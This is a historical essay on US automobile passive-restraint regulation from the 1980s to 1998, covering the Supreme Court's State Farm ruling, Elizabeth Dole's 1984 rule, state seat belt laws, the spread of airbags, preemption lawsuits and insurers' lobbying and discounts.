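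A manual belt starts every trip unfastened, while a detachable automatic belt stays as the occupant last left it, so someone who reconnects it once will wear it on later trips until they undo it. Suppose a driver who finds the belt undone fastens it with probability *q*, and a driver who finds it fastened undoes it with probability *p*. The driver then wears a manual belt on a share *q* of trips and a detachable automatic belt on a long-run share of *q*/(*p* + *q*). If both probabilities are 20 percent, the automatic belt raises use from 20 to 50 percent of trips. For someone who never fastens a belt, *q* is zero, and the automatic belt makes no difference once they have undone it.

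The effect on national belt use therefore depends on how many people wear belts occasionally. NHTSA's surveys suggested that 40 to 50 percent of people wore them at least sometimes, and that 20 to 40 percent were firmly opposed to wearing them. Those figures would easily allow a 13-point increase, but nobody had measured *p* for the belts manufacturers were planning.

The majority also faulted NHTSA for treating continuous belts like the interlock. A continuous belt does not stop the car from starting, and the agency had not explained why people would resent it as much.

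Justice Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justices Powell and O'Connor, thought NHTSA's explanation on detachable belts was adequate, "while by no means a model". The agency had accepted that belt use would probably rise a little but concluded that the gain would not be worth the cost. He also considered it reasonable for the agency not to rely on data from people who had bought their automatic belts voluntarily and whose cars had interlocks.

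Rehnquist was probably right that the data could not settle the question, and the majority did not really claim otherwise. The two sides differed over how much an agency must explain when it acts on a guess. White wanted NHTSA to explain why inertia would not raise belt use much, which seems a modest demand. The agency's own studies had found that many people did not wear belts because they forgot or could not be bothered, and inertia would help with that problem.

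### A new administration's right to change its mind

Rehnquist also wrote that NHTSA's new view seemed to be related to the election of a president from a different party. He said one administration may worry more than another about public resistance or uncertain benefits. He called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules, as long as it stays within the limits set by Congress.

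This is a strong argument, because the 1977 rule came about the same way. Brock Adams had replaced William Coleman's demonstration plan within months of a change of president, on much the same evidence. If Adams could give public resistance less weight than Coleman had, Lewis could give it more. A court that allowed only the first change would be favouring regulation, and voters would have less say over how agencies use the discretion Congress gives them.

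But the D.C. Circuit had also examined Adams's reasons closely when it upheld his rule in 1979, because he had reversed Coleman's decision. Rehnquist himself agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it was abandoning airbags and continuous belts, since it had given no explanation. Under his position, a new administration may weigh the evidence differently, but must still consider the obvious alternatives.

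### What the ruling left undecided

The Supreme Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration, without ordering anyone to install airbags or setting a new deadline. The justices said NHTSA had enough justification to suspend the requirement while it reconsidered, but not to rescind it. Rehnquist noted that the agency could still withdraw the whole standard if it gave a rational explanation.

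The car makers had meanwhile gained time. They began dismantling their passive restraint programmes within hours of the October 1981 announcement, more than six weeks before the withdrawal took legal effect, and later told the D.C. Circuit that they would need at least a year to restore them. When that court asked NHTSA in August 1982 whether manufacturers could comply by September 1983, the agency, relying on what the companies had told it, answered that September 1985 was the earliest practicable date. Although the insurers had won in court, this date was three years later than the deadline NHTSA had cancelled.

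After the ruling, the Department of Transportation could no longer get rid of the requirement by doing nothing. It had to defend a new withdrawal, restore the rule or write a different one. In October 1983 it proposed several alternative amendments to Standard 208, and in July 1984 it chose a compromise.

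## How airbags became standard, 1984 to 1998

Elizabeth Dole, who became Secretary of Transportation in 1983, announced a compromise on July 11, 1984. Her rule again required passive restraints in every new car and let manufacturers choose the device, but the requirement would lapse if enough states passed laws making people wear seat belts.

According to Albaum, who interviewed several of the officials involved, the department's lawyers thought the Supreme Court's ruling had made it very hard to defend withdrawing the requirement again. The White House was still sceptical of any requirement. State belt laws offered a compromise because they would save lives immediately at little cost and leave the decision to the states. By then 47 states had passed laws on child seats, so belt laws no longer looked hopeless.

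Dole also wanted airbags on the road. James Burnley, her general counsel, recalled that she considered a fleet of cars with automatic belts the worst outcome, because owners could easily disable the belts.

### How the 1984 rule worked

The rule took effect over four years, on a schedule given in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1987), which defended the rule in court. Each manufacturer had to put passive restraints in 10 percent of the cars it built in the year beginning September 1, 1986, 25 percent the next year, 40 percent the year after, and 100 percent from September 1, 1989.

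A car that protected the driver with something other than an automatic belt, in practice an airbag, counted as one and a half cars. A company that built a million cars in the first year could therefore comply by equipping 100,000 of them with automatic belts or about 67,000 with driver's airbags, though the front passenger still needed passive protection. This bonus was useful only during the phase-in, because after that every car had to comply.

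The trapdoor clause would cancel the whole requirement if, by April 1, 1989, states with at least two-thirds of the population had passed belt laws that met certain conditions. A qualifying law had to:

- require people in the outer front seats to wear lap and shoulder belts, with exceptions only for medical reasons;
- set a fine of at least $25;
- allow courts to reduce the damages of an injured person who had not worn a belt;
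- include programmes to educate the public and evaluate the law;
- take effect by September 1, 1989.

The department's estimates show what it might gain or lose by the exchange. They give the number of deaths each measure would prevent in a year once every car had the equipment or every state had a law, compared with a baseline of 12.5 percent of people wearing manual belts.

| Measure | Low | Middle | High |
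|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags alone | 3,780 | 6,190 | 8,630 |
| Automatic belts, 20 percent use | 520 | 750 | 980 |
| Automatic belts, 70 percent use | 5,030 | 6,270 | 7,510 |
| Belt laws, 40 percent use | 2,830 | 3,220 | 3,590 |
| Belt laws, 70 percent use | 5,920 | 6,720 | 7,510 |

On the middle estimates, belt laws would prevent as many deaths as airbags only if about two-thirds of people obeyed them. But the laws would work at once, while airbags would spread only as people replaced their cars. If that took ten years at a steady rate, airbags would prevent about 31,000 deaths over the decade, and belt laws with only 40 percent use would prevent about 32,000. After that, airbags would prevent nearly twice as many deaths each year as the belt laws. Belt laws with such low use were therefore a reasonable substitute for airbags for a decade but a poor permanent one, and Dole's conditions set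 no minimum level of belt use.

Insurers and safety groups asked why the country could not have both passive restraints and belt laws. The department answered that people might resist passive restraints, and that the chance to avoid the requirement would give states a reason to pass belt laws. The second argument had some merit, because states had refused to pass such laws for more than a decade.

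Dole also rejected a rule that would have required airbags alone. Her department expected airbags to add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace, and worried that a mandate might turn the public against them. Abeles reports that she expected competition, pride in their own cars and the risk of being sued over poor equipment to keep manufacturers from all choosing the cheapest device. She was mostly wrong for the first three years, when manufacturers overwhelmingly chose automatic belts.

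### Why the trapdoor never opened

The car makers founded Traffic Safety Now to campaign for state seat belt laws. Supporters of passive restraints had wanted such laws for years, but now each law that met Dole's conditions would bring the end of the federal requirement closer, so they lobbied for laws that broke at least one of the conditions.

The car makers needed qualifying laws in states with two-thirds of the population, which gave their opponents an advantage because they only had to prevent such laws in states with slightly more than a third.

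New York passed the first law just before Dole announced her rule. It set a maximum fine of $50 but no minimum, and Governor Mario Cuomo added a memorandum that treated shoulder belts as optional for people who found them uncomfortable. New Jersey capped its fine at $20. Illinois barred courts from reducing damages for people who had not worn a belt. California added a clause its negotiators called a "poison pill", which would repeal the law if the department counted it towards the two-thirds. A lawyer at State Farm's law firm told Albaum that the firm had introduced the idea.

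The department refused to say whether any law qualified. Burnley and Diane Steed, the head of NHTSA, later said they wanted the process to run its course and produce as many belt laws and passive restraints as possible. Burnley nevertheless said that he and Dole had been dismayed by laws deliberately written to fail the conditions, because the conditions were meant to make the laws enforceable.

By March 1987, belt laws covered about 70 percent of the population, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The car makers' campaign had therefore passed the two-thirds threshold, but the laws did not have the required wording.

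State Farm had meanwhile sued to remove the clause that would cancel the passive-restraint requirement if enough states passed seat belt laws. In *State Farm v. Dole*, it argued that the department could not hand its authority to the states and had not seriously considered combining belt laws with passive restraints. New York joined the case and also challenged the rest of the rule, arguing that Dole should have required airbags, belts that could not be detached, or both. The D.C. Circuit heard the arguments twice because one of the judges died.

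On September 18, 1986, the court ruled that the challenge to the trapdoor was not ripe for decision because the cancellation it allowed might never happen. The court also rejected New York's other arguments. Judge Mikva, who had written the 1982 opinion in the insurers' favor, dissented from that part of the ruling.

The insurers lost the motion, but the court's comments helped them. The court observed that laws covering half the population apparently did not meet the conditions for canceling the requirement, which was already enough to prevent cancellation. It added that the insurers could return to court if Dole relaxed the conditions to make such laws count. The easiest way to cancel the requirement would therefore have led to another lawsuit. Brian O'Neill, the new president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, declared that the requirement would stand.

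The deadline passed on April 1, 1989, with little public notice. Albaum found no clear evidence of whether Dole ever expected states to pass enough belt laws to cancel the passive-restraint requirement. She may have meant to get both belt laws and passive restraints, but she never said so.

### The rise in belt use

NHTSA's survey of drivers in 19 cities shows how much belt use changed:

| Year | Drivers wearing belts |
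|---|---|
| 1984 | 14 percent |
| 1985 | 21 percent |
| 1986 | 30 percent |
| 1987 | 42 percent |
| 1989 | 46 percent |
| 1991 | 51 percent |

Albaum attributes the increase in seat belt use to both the new laws and automatic belts. But automatic belts can explain very little of the rise before 1988. In the first year of the phase-in, only one new car in ten had to have a passive restraint. If cars last about ten years, that was roughly 1 percent of the cars on the road. The laws and the publicity that came with them must account for most of the increase from 14 to 42 percent.

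The laws varied in how well they worked. The Justice Department reported belt use after enactment of 23 percent in Kansas, 46 percent in New York and 75 percent in North Carolina. At the end of 1986, only 8 of the 25 states with belt laws allowed police to stop a driver just for being unbelted. Albaum partly blames the insurers and safety groups for these limits on police. However, Dole's conditions allowed laws with such limits, so weakening police powers would not have helped prevent the federal automatic restraint requirement from being rescinded.

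Automatic belts also did better than NHTSA had predicted in 1981, when it withdrew the earlier rule and declined to forecast even a 5-point increase in use. In 1987, the 19-city survey found that 77 percent of drivers with non-motorised three-point automatic belts wore them, as did 99 percent of drivers with motorised belts that had no disconnect. These figures somewhat overstate the belts' effect, since people with new cars may buckle up more than others and many of them now lived under belt laws. Use had also slipped by 1991. Motorised shoulder belts usually came with a separate lap belt, and Abeles notes that people could be lulled into leaving it unfastened.

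### Government cars and the first options

Raymond Peck, the NHTSA head who withdrew the rule in 1981, spent much of the rest of his term asking companies to sell airbags voluntarily. His efforts helped keep the few remaining suppliers in business.

He visited Mercedes-Benz in Germany soon after the withdrawal, and in January 1983 the company announced driver's airbags for its American cars. It called them a "supplemental restraint system", to be used with a seat belt and no longer as a replacement for one, and every other manufacturer copied the description. The wording may have helped against lawsuits, but it also reflected what car engineers believed.

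Peck and Ford also arranged for the General Services Administration, the agency that buys cars for the federal government, to order 5,000 compact cars with driver's airbags. Ford agreed in April 1984 to supply Tempos for the order. NHTSA paid for a smaller trial through a $458,000 contract to fit airbags to up to 500 police cars.

Selling airbags to the public was harder, though Mercedes-Benz quickly sold all it could make and had made driver's airbags standard across its range by the 1986 model year. Ford offered one on the 1986 Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz for $830, a price its safety director admitted was unattractive. The insurance institute expected about 5 percent of buyers, or some 17,500, to choose it, but Ford had sold only 749 by February 1987.

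Dealers were unenthusiastic, and customers had to order the airbag specially. Ford's chief executive wrote to all the dealers, and in May the company temporarily cut the price from $815 to $295.

A NHTSA survey early in 1986 helps explain the poor sales. More than 90 percent of people had heard of airbags, and more viewed them favourably than unfavourably. But only a third would pay about the price of a car stereo with a cassette player, which was close to the department's estimate for an airbag. Peck had predicted in 1982 that his approach would put airbags in cars sooner than the requirement would. The Tempo suggests that voluntary sales could work for expensive cars but would have taken much longer to put airbags in ordinary ones.

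### Ford's bargain over the passenger seat

Ford saw a flaw in the phase-in bonus. A car with a driver's airbag still needed an automatic belt or a second airbag for the passenger, so engineers had to design two new systems for one car. In August 1985 NHTSA agreed to count a car with a driver's airbag and an ordinary manual belt for the passenger as one complying car. But this concession would end with the phase-in, after which every car would need passive protection in both front seats.

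In June 1986, Ford asked NHTSA to extend the exemption that let cars with a driver's airbag have a manual belt on the passenger side. The company said it still had to solve several problems with passenger airbags, including how the igniter behaved in the cold and, most importantly, the danger to children sitting too close. It said it did not have enough engineers to do this while redesigning all its cars for the 1990 deadline. Without an extension, Ford argued, manufacturers would use automatic belts everywhere and airbags would disappear. With an extension, Ford said it would probably put driver's airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year.

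Steed worried that agreeing might seem to undermine Dole's rule, and had suggested that Ford first talk to the insurance institute. The institute's board supported the extension but wanted it to end before the 1994 model year. Albaum sat on that board, so his favourable account of the deal is not independent. Joan Claybrook, the former head of NHTSA, and Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety opposed it. They thought Ford had enough engineers, was exaggerating the problems and cared only about profit.

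In March 1987, NHTSA granted the extension until September 1, 1993. General Motors said it would build half a million cars with driver's airbags in the 1990 model year and perhaps nearly 3 million in the 1992 model year.

Later deaths showed that Ford was right about the danger to children. But the extra four years did not solve the problem, and manufacturers sold passenger airbags anyway. The case for the extension is stronger on the driver's side, where the extra time let a company comply with one airbag instead of two new devices, making the airbag far more competitive with automatic belts.

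### Chrysler, Culpeper and the rush to airbags

Lee Iacocca complained to President Nixon about airbags in 1971 and repeated his opposition in a best-selling autobiography. In May 1988 Iacocca, by then the head of Chrysler, announced that the company would make driver's airbags standard equipment. Chrysler ran full-page advertisements that read, "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?"

Iacocca's conversion to airbags was less sudden than the advertisements implied. More than a year earlier, Chrysler had told a Senate committee that it would make driver's airbags standard on at least one 1988 model and on most of its cars by 1990. Ford responded to Iacocca's announcement within weeks by promising standard airbags for both front seats in the 1989 Lincoln Continental.

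On March 12, 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on near Culpeper, Virginia. Both drivers walked away, though only one had been wearing a belt. The insurance institute documented the crash and acquired the cars, and Chrysler featured the crash in a large television campaign. Helen Petrauskas, a Ford executive, thought news stories about crashes like this one created more demand for airbags than any of the companies' marketing.

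The table shows the share of new cars with airbags and the federal requirement for each model year. The 1989 share is an estimate that assumes total sales were about the same as in 1990.

| Model year | New cars with at least a driver's airbag | Federal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | About 6 percent | Passive restraints of any kind in 40 percent of cars |
| 1990 | 27 percent | Passive restraints in every car; a driver's airbag was enough |
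| 1992 | About half | The same |
| 1994 | 91 percent of models | Passive protection for both front seats |
| 1995 | Almost all; 90 percent had two airbags | The same |
| 1998 | All | Airbags for both front seats |

The Culpeper crash cannot have caused the jump in 1990, because it happened halfway through that model year. At the end of 1988, manufacturers and suppliers were already telling the insurance institute to expect 3.3 million cars with driver's airbags in the 1990 model year, though the actual number was about 2.3 million. The companies had made those plans with a federal deadline approaching, and Ford had done so after very poor sales of optional airbags.

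Publicity and competition better explain the spread of airbags that followed. According to Abeles, American manufacturers put airbags in a third of their 1990 cars, and Japanese manufacturers, which mostly used automatic belts, put them in 6 percent. Two years later, the Japanese share was 54 percent, slightly higher than the American one. The Japanese companies were already complying with the rule, so no new requirement forced them to switch.

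### Congress requires the airbag itself

Dole's rule did not cover light trucks, which included vans, pickups and utility vehicles, although Americans were buying about 5 million of them a year. In March 1991 NHTSA extended the passive restraint requirement to these vehicles, phasing it in over the 1995 to 1998 model years. It still allowed detachable automatic belts.

By then, four senators had introduced a bill that specifically required airbags. One of them, Brock Adams, had issued the 1977 rule as Secretary of Transportation. The car makers' association did not object to the bill's aim, but it wanted more time and a performance standard instead of a required device. The insurance industry took no position, and President George H. W. Bush's administration did not oppose the bill.

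The provision became part of the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act (ISTEA), a $155 billion transportation law that Bush signed on December 18, 1991. It required airbags for the driver and front passenger, together with manual lap and shoulder belts, on this schedule:

| Built on or after | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 1996 | At least 95 percent | No airbag requirement |
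| September 1, 1997 | All | At least 80 percent; a driver's airbag was enough |
| September 1, 1998 | All | All, with airbags for both front seats |

Albaum gives the 1995 model year as the first deadline for cars, but the wording of the requirement, which Abeles quotes, supports the later date. The original bill would have required airbags for both front seats in every car by September 1995, so manufacturers did get more time.

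Automatic belts could no longer satisfy the law, but they were unpopular. Abeles suggests that some buyers chose an airbag mainly to avoid an automatic belt. In the summer of 1991, the manufacturers were already planning to phase the belts out.

The Act therefore changed less for cars than its wording suggests. Almost every new car had an airbag by the 1995 model year, two years before the first deadline. The Act probably mattered more for passenger airbags in light trucks. In 1995, 85 percent of new light trucks had a driver's airbag, but only 18 percent had one for the passenger.

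### Buyers or regulators?

The economists Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston argued in 1995 that demand for airbags had grown gradually, so manufacturers had been right to introduce them gradually. They took this as a reason to doubt the value of safety regulation. Albaum objects that they ignored how regulation kept airbags from disappearing in the 1980s, when hardly anyone was buying them.

He has the better argument about the 1980s. Dole's rule set a deadline and also changed what airbags had to compete with. On the department's figures, a pair of front airbags cost $320 more than manual belts. Once every car needed passive restraints, the alternative was perhaps a motorised automatic belt, which cost $180 more than manual belts, so the extra cost of choosing airbags fell to $140. Manufacturers' estimates for airbags were much higher, so the real gap was probably larger, but the rule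 would have narrowed it in the same way.

Mannering and Winston's case is stronger for the 1990s. The Japanese manufacturers' switch supports it, as does evidence from Europe, where no government required airbags. Forecasters expected 40 to 50 percent of new European cars to have driver's airbags in 1995. But European demand rose sharply only after the American experience became widely known, so Europe is an imperfect test of what the market would have done alone. Still, the European evidence suggests that airbags would eventually have spread without the 1991 Act, though more slowly.

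Mashaw and Harfst see airbags as part of a larger change at NHTSA, in which the agency increasingly required devices that companies were already installing instead of forcing them to develop new technology. This approach avoided lawsuits but may have led to more deaths. Their account fits the 1991 Act well, except that Congress, not NHTSA, chose the airbag. It fits the 1984 rule less well, because Mercedes-Benz was then the only company selling airbags in the United States, and most manufacturers were asking the department to drop the requirement.

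Even so, Dole accommodated the industry in ways that her predecessors had not. She let companies begin with a tenth of their cars, rewarded airbags as the better device instead of requiring them, and offered a way out of the mandate that companies spent years pursuing. They still had to design passive restraints, because the first quota fell due in September 1986, long before anyone could know whether they would escape the mandate.

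## Lawsuits and insurers

Besides regulators and buyers, crash victims and insurers could make it expensive for a car maker to leave airbags out. People hurt in cars without airbags sued, but the lawsuits mostly failed. Insurers charged less to cover cars that had airbags, but the discounts were too small to sell many of them. Insurers had more success in Congress and the courts.

### Suing over a missing airbag

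In 1981 Patricia Wood was riding without a seat belt in a 1976 General Motors Blazer when it left the road and hit a tree. The crash left her quadriplegic. She sued General Motors in federal court in Massachusetts, claiming that the Blazer was defectively designed because it had no airbag or other passive restraint. The case reached the Supreme Court, which asked the government for its opinion. The Justice Department replied in March 1990 with its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*.

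The details of a design-defect claim vary by state, but the plaintiff generally has to show that a safer design was feasible when the company built the car, that not using it was unreasonable, and that it would have prevented or reduced the injury. She does not have to show that the company caused the crash, because her claim concerns the second collision, between the occupant and the inside of the car. Courts had only begun to accept such claims when Congress passed the 1966 Act.

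Wood would have had trouble with at least two of these points. General Motors was selling airbags in 1976, but only in large cars, and it could have told a jury that nobody had designed one for a truck-based vehicle. It could also have pointed out that Wood was not wearing her seat belt. Still, a company that had never sold an airbag could have argued more easily that airbags were not ready. General Motors' trial sales of airbags in the 1970s gave plaintiffs evidence to use against the company, which was another reason for a cautious manufacturer not to go first.

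No 1980s verdict in a suit over a missing airbag seems to have survived to a final judgment. The Justice Department wrote that it knew of none, though that would not count cases that companies settled. To show what was at stake, it listed awards in other product liability cases: $4.75 million against General Motors, $2.35 million against Toyota and more than $6 million against Ford.

Awards like these would have made airbags the cheaper choice only if enough families had sued and won. The Department of Transportation's middle estimate in 1984 was that airbags in every car would prevent 6,190 deaths a year. With about 11 million new cars sold each year, that is roughly 560 deaths over the lifetime of each million cars. At the department's estimate of $320 each, airbags for a million cars would have cost $320 million. Leaving them out would therefore have cost a company more than installing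 them only if it paid an average of more than about $570,000 for each preventable death. The average award would have had to be about $5.7 million, near the top of the government's list, if one family in ten sued and won, and $57 million if one in a hundred did.

This leaves out serious injuries such as Wood's, which could lead to larger awards than deaths. It also leaves out that a company pays for airbags when it builds the car and for lawsuits years later, and can usually pass the cost of the airbags on to buyers. Lawsuits could have become a strong reason to install airbags only if plaintiffs had won often.

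### The preemption defence

The car makers' best defence was preemption, the principle that federal law displaces conflicting state law. They argued that Standard 208 had let them install belts instead of airbags, so a state court could not punish them for choosing belts.

One section of the 1966 Act barred states from setting standards that differed from federal ones, while another preserved common-law liability for companies that met the federal standards. These sections could conflict because, although a jury verdict is not formally a safety standard, a company that has to pay millions whenever it leaves out an airbag may feel much the same pressure as it would under a state law requiring airbags.

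The trial judge let Wood's claim go ahead, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision. The majority thought Congress could not have foreseen in 1966 that lawsuits would have the effect of state safety standards. It also thought that allowing such suits would undermine national uniformity. The only dissenter, Judge Bruce Selya, replied that Congress had preserved these suits, and that a manufacturer could always keep its design and pay the damages.

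The Justice Department rejected the majority's reasoning but reached a similar result for new cars. It said that Congress had accepted some tension between uniform standards and compensation for victims when it put both sections in the Act. It also rejected General Motors' claim that because a federal standard gave the company a choice, it had a right not to be sued over that choice. Federal standards are minimums, and almost any design that meets one is "permitted" in that sense, so accepting General Motors' argument would have given manufacturers the immunity that Congress had refused them.

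The government thought the 1984 rule was different because Elizabeth Dole had wanted a variety of passive restraints. She had rejected an airbags-only rule because she thought variety would help the public accept passive restraints, encourage better automatic belts and give NHTSA more data. If juries made companies pay for every missing airbag, they would put airbags in every car and the variety would disappear.

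This reasoning applied poorly to Wood's case. General Motors had built her Blazer eight years before Dole's rule, which did not cover that type of vehicle. The government admitted that her claim might therefore survive, but added that a verdict about a 1976 vehicle could still push companies towards airbags in their 1990 models. It advised the Supreme Court not to take the case. By then three federal appeals courts and three state appellate courts had ruled for the manufacturers on this question, and only one court, in Pennsylvania, had ruled for a plaintiff.

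The Supreme Court settled the question in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord. She was wearing her lap and shoulder belts, but the car had no airbag. The Court ruled five to four that federal law preempted her claim, for much the same reason the government had given in 1990. Justice Breyer wrote for the majority that the 1984 rule deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually, and that a state-law duty to install airbags would have obstructed that goal.

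Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that the rule's quotas were minimums, so Honda could have put airbags in every car in 1987. He argued that a lawsuit encouraging companies to install airbags sooner would have served the standard's stated purpose of reducing deaths and injuries. He also objected to overriding state law based on a policy that the department had not clearly written into the rule.

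Dole's record partly supports each side. She worried about a public backlash, but she also rewarded companies for choosing airbags over automatic belts. It is hard to believe she would have minded much if fear of lawsuits had led Honda to install more airbags than its quota required.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) showed how much the result in *Geier* depended on the department's reasons for allowing a choice. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt in a rear inner seat. Standard 208 let Mazda install either a lap belt or a lap and shoulder belt in that seat, and Mazda argued that this choice protected it from the lawsuit, as the choice of passive restraints had protected Honda. The Court unanimously disagreed. NHTSA had allowed lap belts there mainly because shoulder belts would have cost more, and it was not seeking a mix of the two types. A choice given to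 manufacturers by a federal rule therefore blocks a lawsuit only when preserving that choice is an important aim of the rule.

Mashaw and Harfst describe an American legal culture that distrusts rules imposed in advance but accepts compensation or punishment after someone has been hurt. The airbag suits fit that description poorly. Opponents spent fifteen years getting the advance rule delayed or withdrawn, and once a weaker version was in force, companies used it to block injured people's claims.

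### Suits over airbags that did harm

A manufacturer could also expect suits over the airbags it did install. At NHTSA's public meeting in August 1969, Chrysler named product liability as one of its main concerns, and Ford raised it too. Douglas Toms, the head of NHTSA, conceded in 1970 that the government should discuss the problem with Congress. In April 1977 Edward Cole, who had retired from General Motors, told Brock Adams that the industry would still need six years to solve the problems of mass production and product liability.

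Cole had some reason to worry. By April 1976, General Motors faced five suits over about 11,000 airbag cars, or roughly one for every 2,200 cars. At that rate, a million airbag cars would have brought about 450 suits. The real number would probably have been much lower, because some of the early cases involved bags that had inflated by accident, and General Motors had since fixed several of the faults. The company would probably also have lost only some of the suits, since a suit is much easier to file than to win.

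Companies could be liable if an airbag they installed injured someone or failed to open. If they were sued for leaving airbags out, they could argue that federal law preempted the suit, and by the end of the 1980s that argument usually worked. Liability alone therefore gave companies a reason to avoid airbags through most of the period when they were deciding whether to install them, so lawsuits are unlikely to explain the rapid spread of airbags from the 1990 model year. At most, some companies planning their cars in the mid-1980s, when they could not yet know how the courts would rule, may have seen a driver's airbag as protection against an unpredictable jury.

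### Why insurers took up the cause

In 1969 car insurers hired William Haddon, who had just left NHTSA, to turn the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety into an active research and publicity organisation. Rising claims had pushed up premiums, and states had responded by regulating insurers more strictly.

Most insurers were slow to support airbags openly. Allstate was the only car insurer to comment on NHTSA's 1970 proposal, and it suggested a modest start, with airbags for the right front passenger in 1973 and for the other seats a year later. Even Haddon did not file a comment. By 1974, when NHTSA proposed its next version of the rule, insurers representing most of the industry's business sided with him.

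Albaum attributes the change mainly to money. During the oil embargo people drove less and fewer died, so state regulators argued that insurers were getting a windfall and should cut their rates. In January 1974 a federal price-control agency froze car insurance premiums until March 17, while inflation was rapidly raising the cost of medical care and repairs. Insurers could not easily charge more, so they looked for ways to pay out less. Better bumpers were one way, and Haddon and Donald Schaffer, Allstate's general counsel, persuaded them that passive restraints were another.

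Insurers wanted better bumpers mainly because of repair bills, which is a good indication that they cared about costs as well as injuries.

### Research, films and lobbying

Allstate bought airbag cars for its own fleet and, by mid-1974, had about 450 large cars from Ford and General Motors. That summer it arranged with Volvo to add 75 smaller ones, the first road test of airbags in smaller cars. It also advertised airbags on television and in newspapers and magazines. In August 1974, while Congress was considering the Wyman amendment, which would have ruled out a passive restraint requirement, Allstate bought space in *The New York Times* and two Washington newspapers for the story of James Jonas, who had bought a second Buick with airbags after he and his wife collided with a pickup at high speed in their first. The people in the pickup were seriously injured, while Jonas sprained a wrist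 and his wife had a hairline fracture of the pelvis.

Insurers also produced evidence that nobody else was collecting. At NHTSA's hearing in May 1975, the insurance institute showed films of cars hitting a barrier at more than 35 miles an hour. Airbags held the dummies back in one car, while the dummies in a car without airbags hit the dashboard and other parts of the interior. In another film, a car braked hard from 36 miles an hour, throwing its adult dummies forward out of position, and then hit a barrier at 19.3 miles an hour. The opening airbags pushed the dummies back into place. This was useful evidence about adults but not about small children, whom the bag could injure by pushing them back.

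In 1977 an affiliate of the institute used claims records to study automatic belts and found that Volkswagen Rabbits equipped with them had a 24 percent lower rate of personal injury claims. Insurers were well placed to do such studies because they saw many injuries that never appeared in fatality statistics.

Their opinion research was less reliable. An institute survey presented in 1976 found that about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that needed no action from them and would pay $12 a month for it. Two years of those payments would have come to $288, but very few of the Oldsmobile buyers in General Motors' survey had shown strong interest in an airbag at $300.

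Government officials were somewhat cautious about the insurers' research. Haddon told Adams in 1977 that airbags with lap belts had done better in real crashes than lap and shoulder belts, but acknowledged the cases were too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Adams rejected the institute's study as too narrow because it covered only frontal crashes.

After Adams issued his rule in June 1977, insurers joined medical organisations and public interest groups to form the National Committee for Automobile Crash Protection, which defended the rule in Congress. The United Auto Workers also joined. Its lobbying may have mattered in the House, where the committee vote was close, but it probably mattered less in the Senate, where the rule survived easily.

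### What a discount was worth

In September 1973 Allstate announced a 30 percent discount for cars with airbags. Nationwide, another large insurer, followed in 1975. But the discount applied only to the parts of a policy that pay for injuries to the policyholder and their passengers, such as medical payments and no-fault cover.

If a buyer keeps a car for *n* years, saves *D* dollars a year and could earn interest at a rate *r*, the discount is worth *D* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*]/*r* when they buy the car. Over ten years at 10 percent interest, it is worth 6.14 times the yearly saving. The table shows the yearly discount needed to repay the price of an airbag, and how much the buyer would have to spend each year on the discounted cover for a 30 percent discount to repay it.

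| Price of airbags | Yearly discount needed | Yearly premium for the discounted cover |
|---|---|---|
| $112, the government's 1977 estimate | $18 | $61 |
| $193, General Motors' 1977 estimate | $31 | $105 |
| $235, Ford's 1977 estimate | $38 | $127 |
| $815, Ford's option on the Tempo in early 1987 | $133 | $442 |

A discount could therefore help to sell a cheap, mass-produced airbag, but it could do little to sell an expensive optional one. Only customers of certain insurers could get the discount. Allstate offered its discount during most of General Motors' trial, and sales were still poor.

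The government was more optimistic in 1977. Using insurers' figures, it estimated that putting airbags in every car would save $32.50 a car, and concluded that this would more than repay the $112 cost. This makes sense only if the saving is yearly. Ten years of such savings, discounted at 10 percent a year, would be worth about $200, which would just cover General Motors' estimate of the cost but not Ford's.

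The condition that every car have airbags matters because a driver's liability insurance pays for injuries to other people, many of whom are in other cars, and an airbag in the driver's own car does not protect them. An insurer therefore saves on liability claims only as airbags spread to the cars its customers hit, so it cannot offer that saving to the first people who buy airbags. A spokesman for the insurance trade associations made roughly this distinction in 1975, when he predicted immediate discounts of 15 to 20 percent on medical and no-fault cover if NHTSA required passive restraints, with further savings on liability and life insurance.

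Insurers had good reason to put more effort into a federal requirement than into discounts, because a requirement would bring them the whole saving and car buyers would pay for the equipment.

Some insurers would not promise even the smaller saving. In August 1981 State Farm, which went to court for passive restraints a few months later, told NHTSA that it would base any discount on its claims experience. This is normal for an insurer, but it meant waiting for data from cars that hardly anyone was buying. Any savings also had to be weighed against a 1984 government estimate, cited by the Justice Department, that airbags would add $18 to insurance costs over a car's life, presumably because a deployed bag would cost $800 to replace.

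Senator John Danforth of Missouri proposed a much larger incentive after the 1981 withdrawal. His bill would have given manufacturers a $300 tax credit for each car with airbags and taxed every car without them. The credit was close to the full cost of the equipment, by the government's later estimate. Insurers supported the bill, but the Treasury and NHTSA opposed it, and it did not become law.

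### Self-interest and safety

Car makers and some economists regarded insurers as a lobby that wanted other people to pay to cut its costs, and they were largely right. If airbags added $200 to the price of a car and saved insurers $100 in claims, insurers could gain from a requirement even if it cost the country more than it was worth.

Competition and state regulators tend to turn lower claims into lower premiums, so insurers may not keep the extra profit for long. An insurer gains most when claims are falling faster than premiums, or when it is not allowed to raise its premiums. Many insurers could not raise theirs in 1974, which helps explain why most of the industry became interested in airbags then and not in 1970, when the evidence was already fairly promising.

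The studies that insurers paid for also deserve scrutiny. The cost-benefit analysis that Allstate commissioned from John DeLorean, a former General Motors executive, was much more favourable to airbags than NHTSA's own. In 1981 William Nordhaus, a Yale economist supported by a group of insurers, told NHTSA that a passive restraint standard would bring net benefits of $2.5 billion. At the same hearing Henry Grabowski presented an unsponsored study he had done with Richard Arnould. It found large benefits from automatic belts but essentially none from airbags, because they cost so much.

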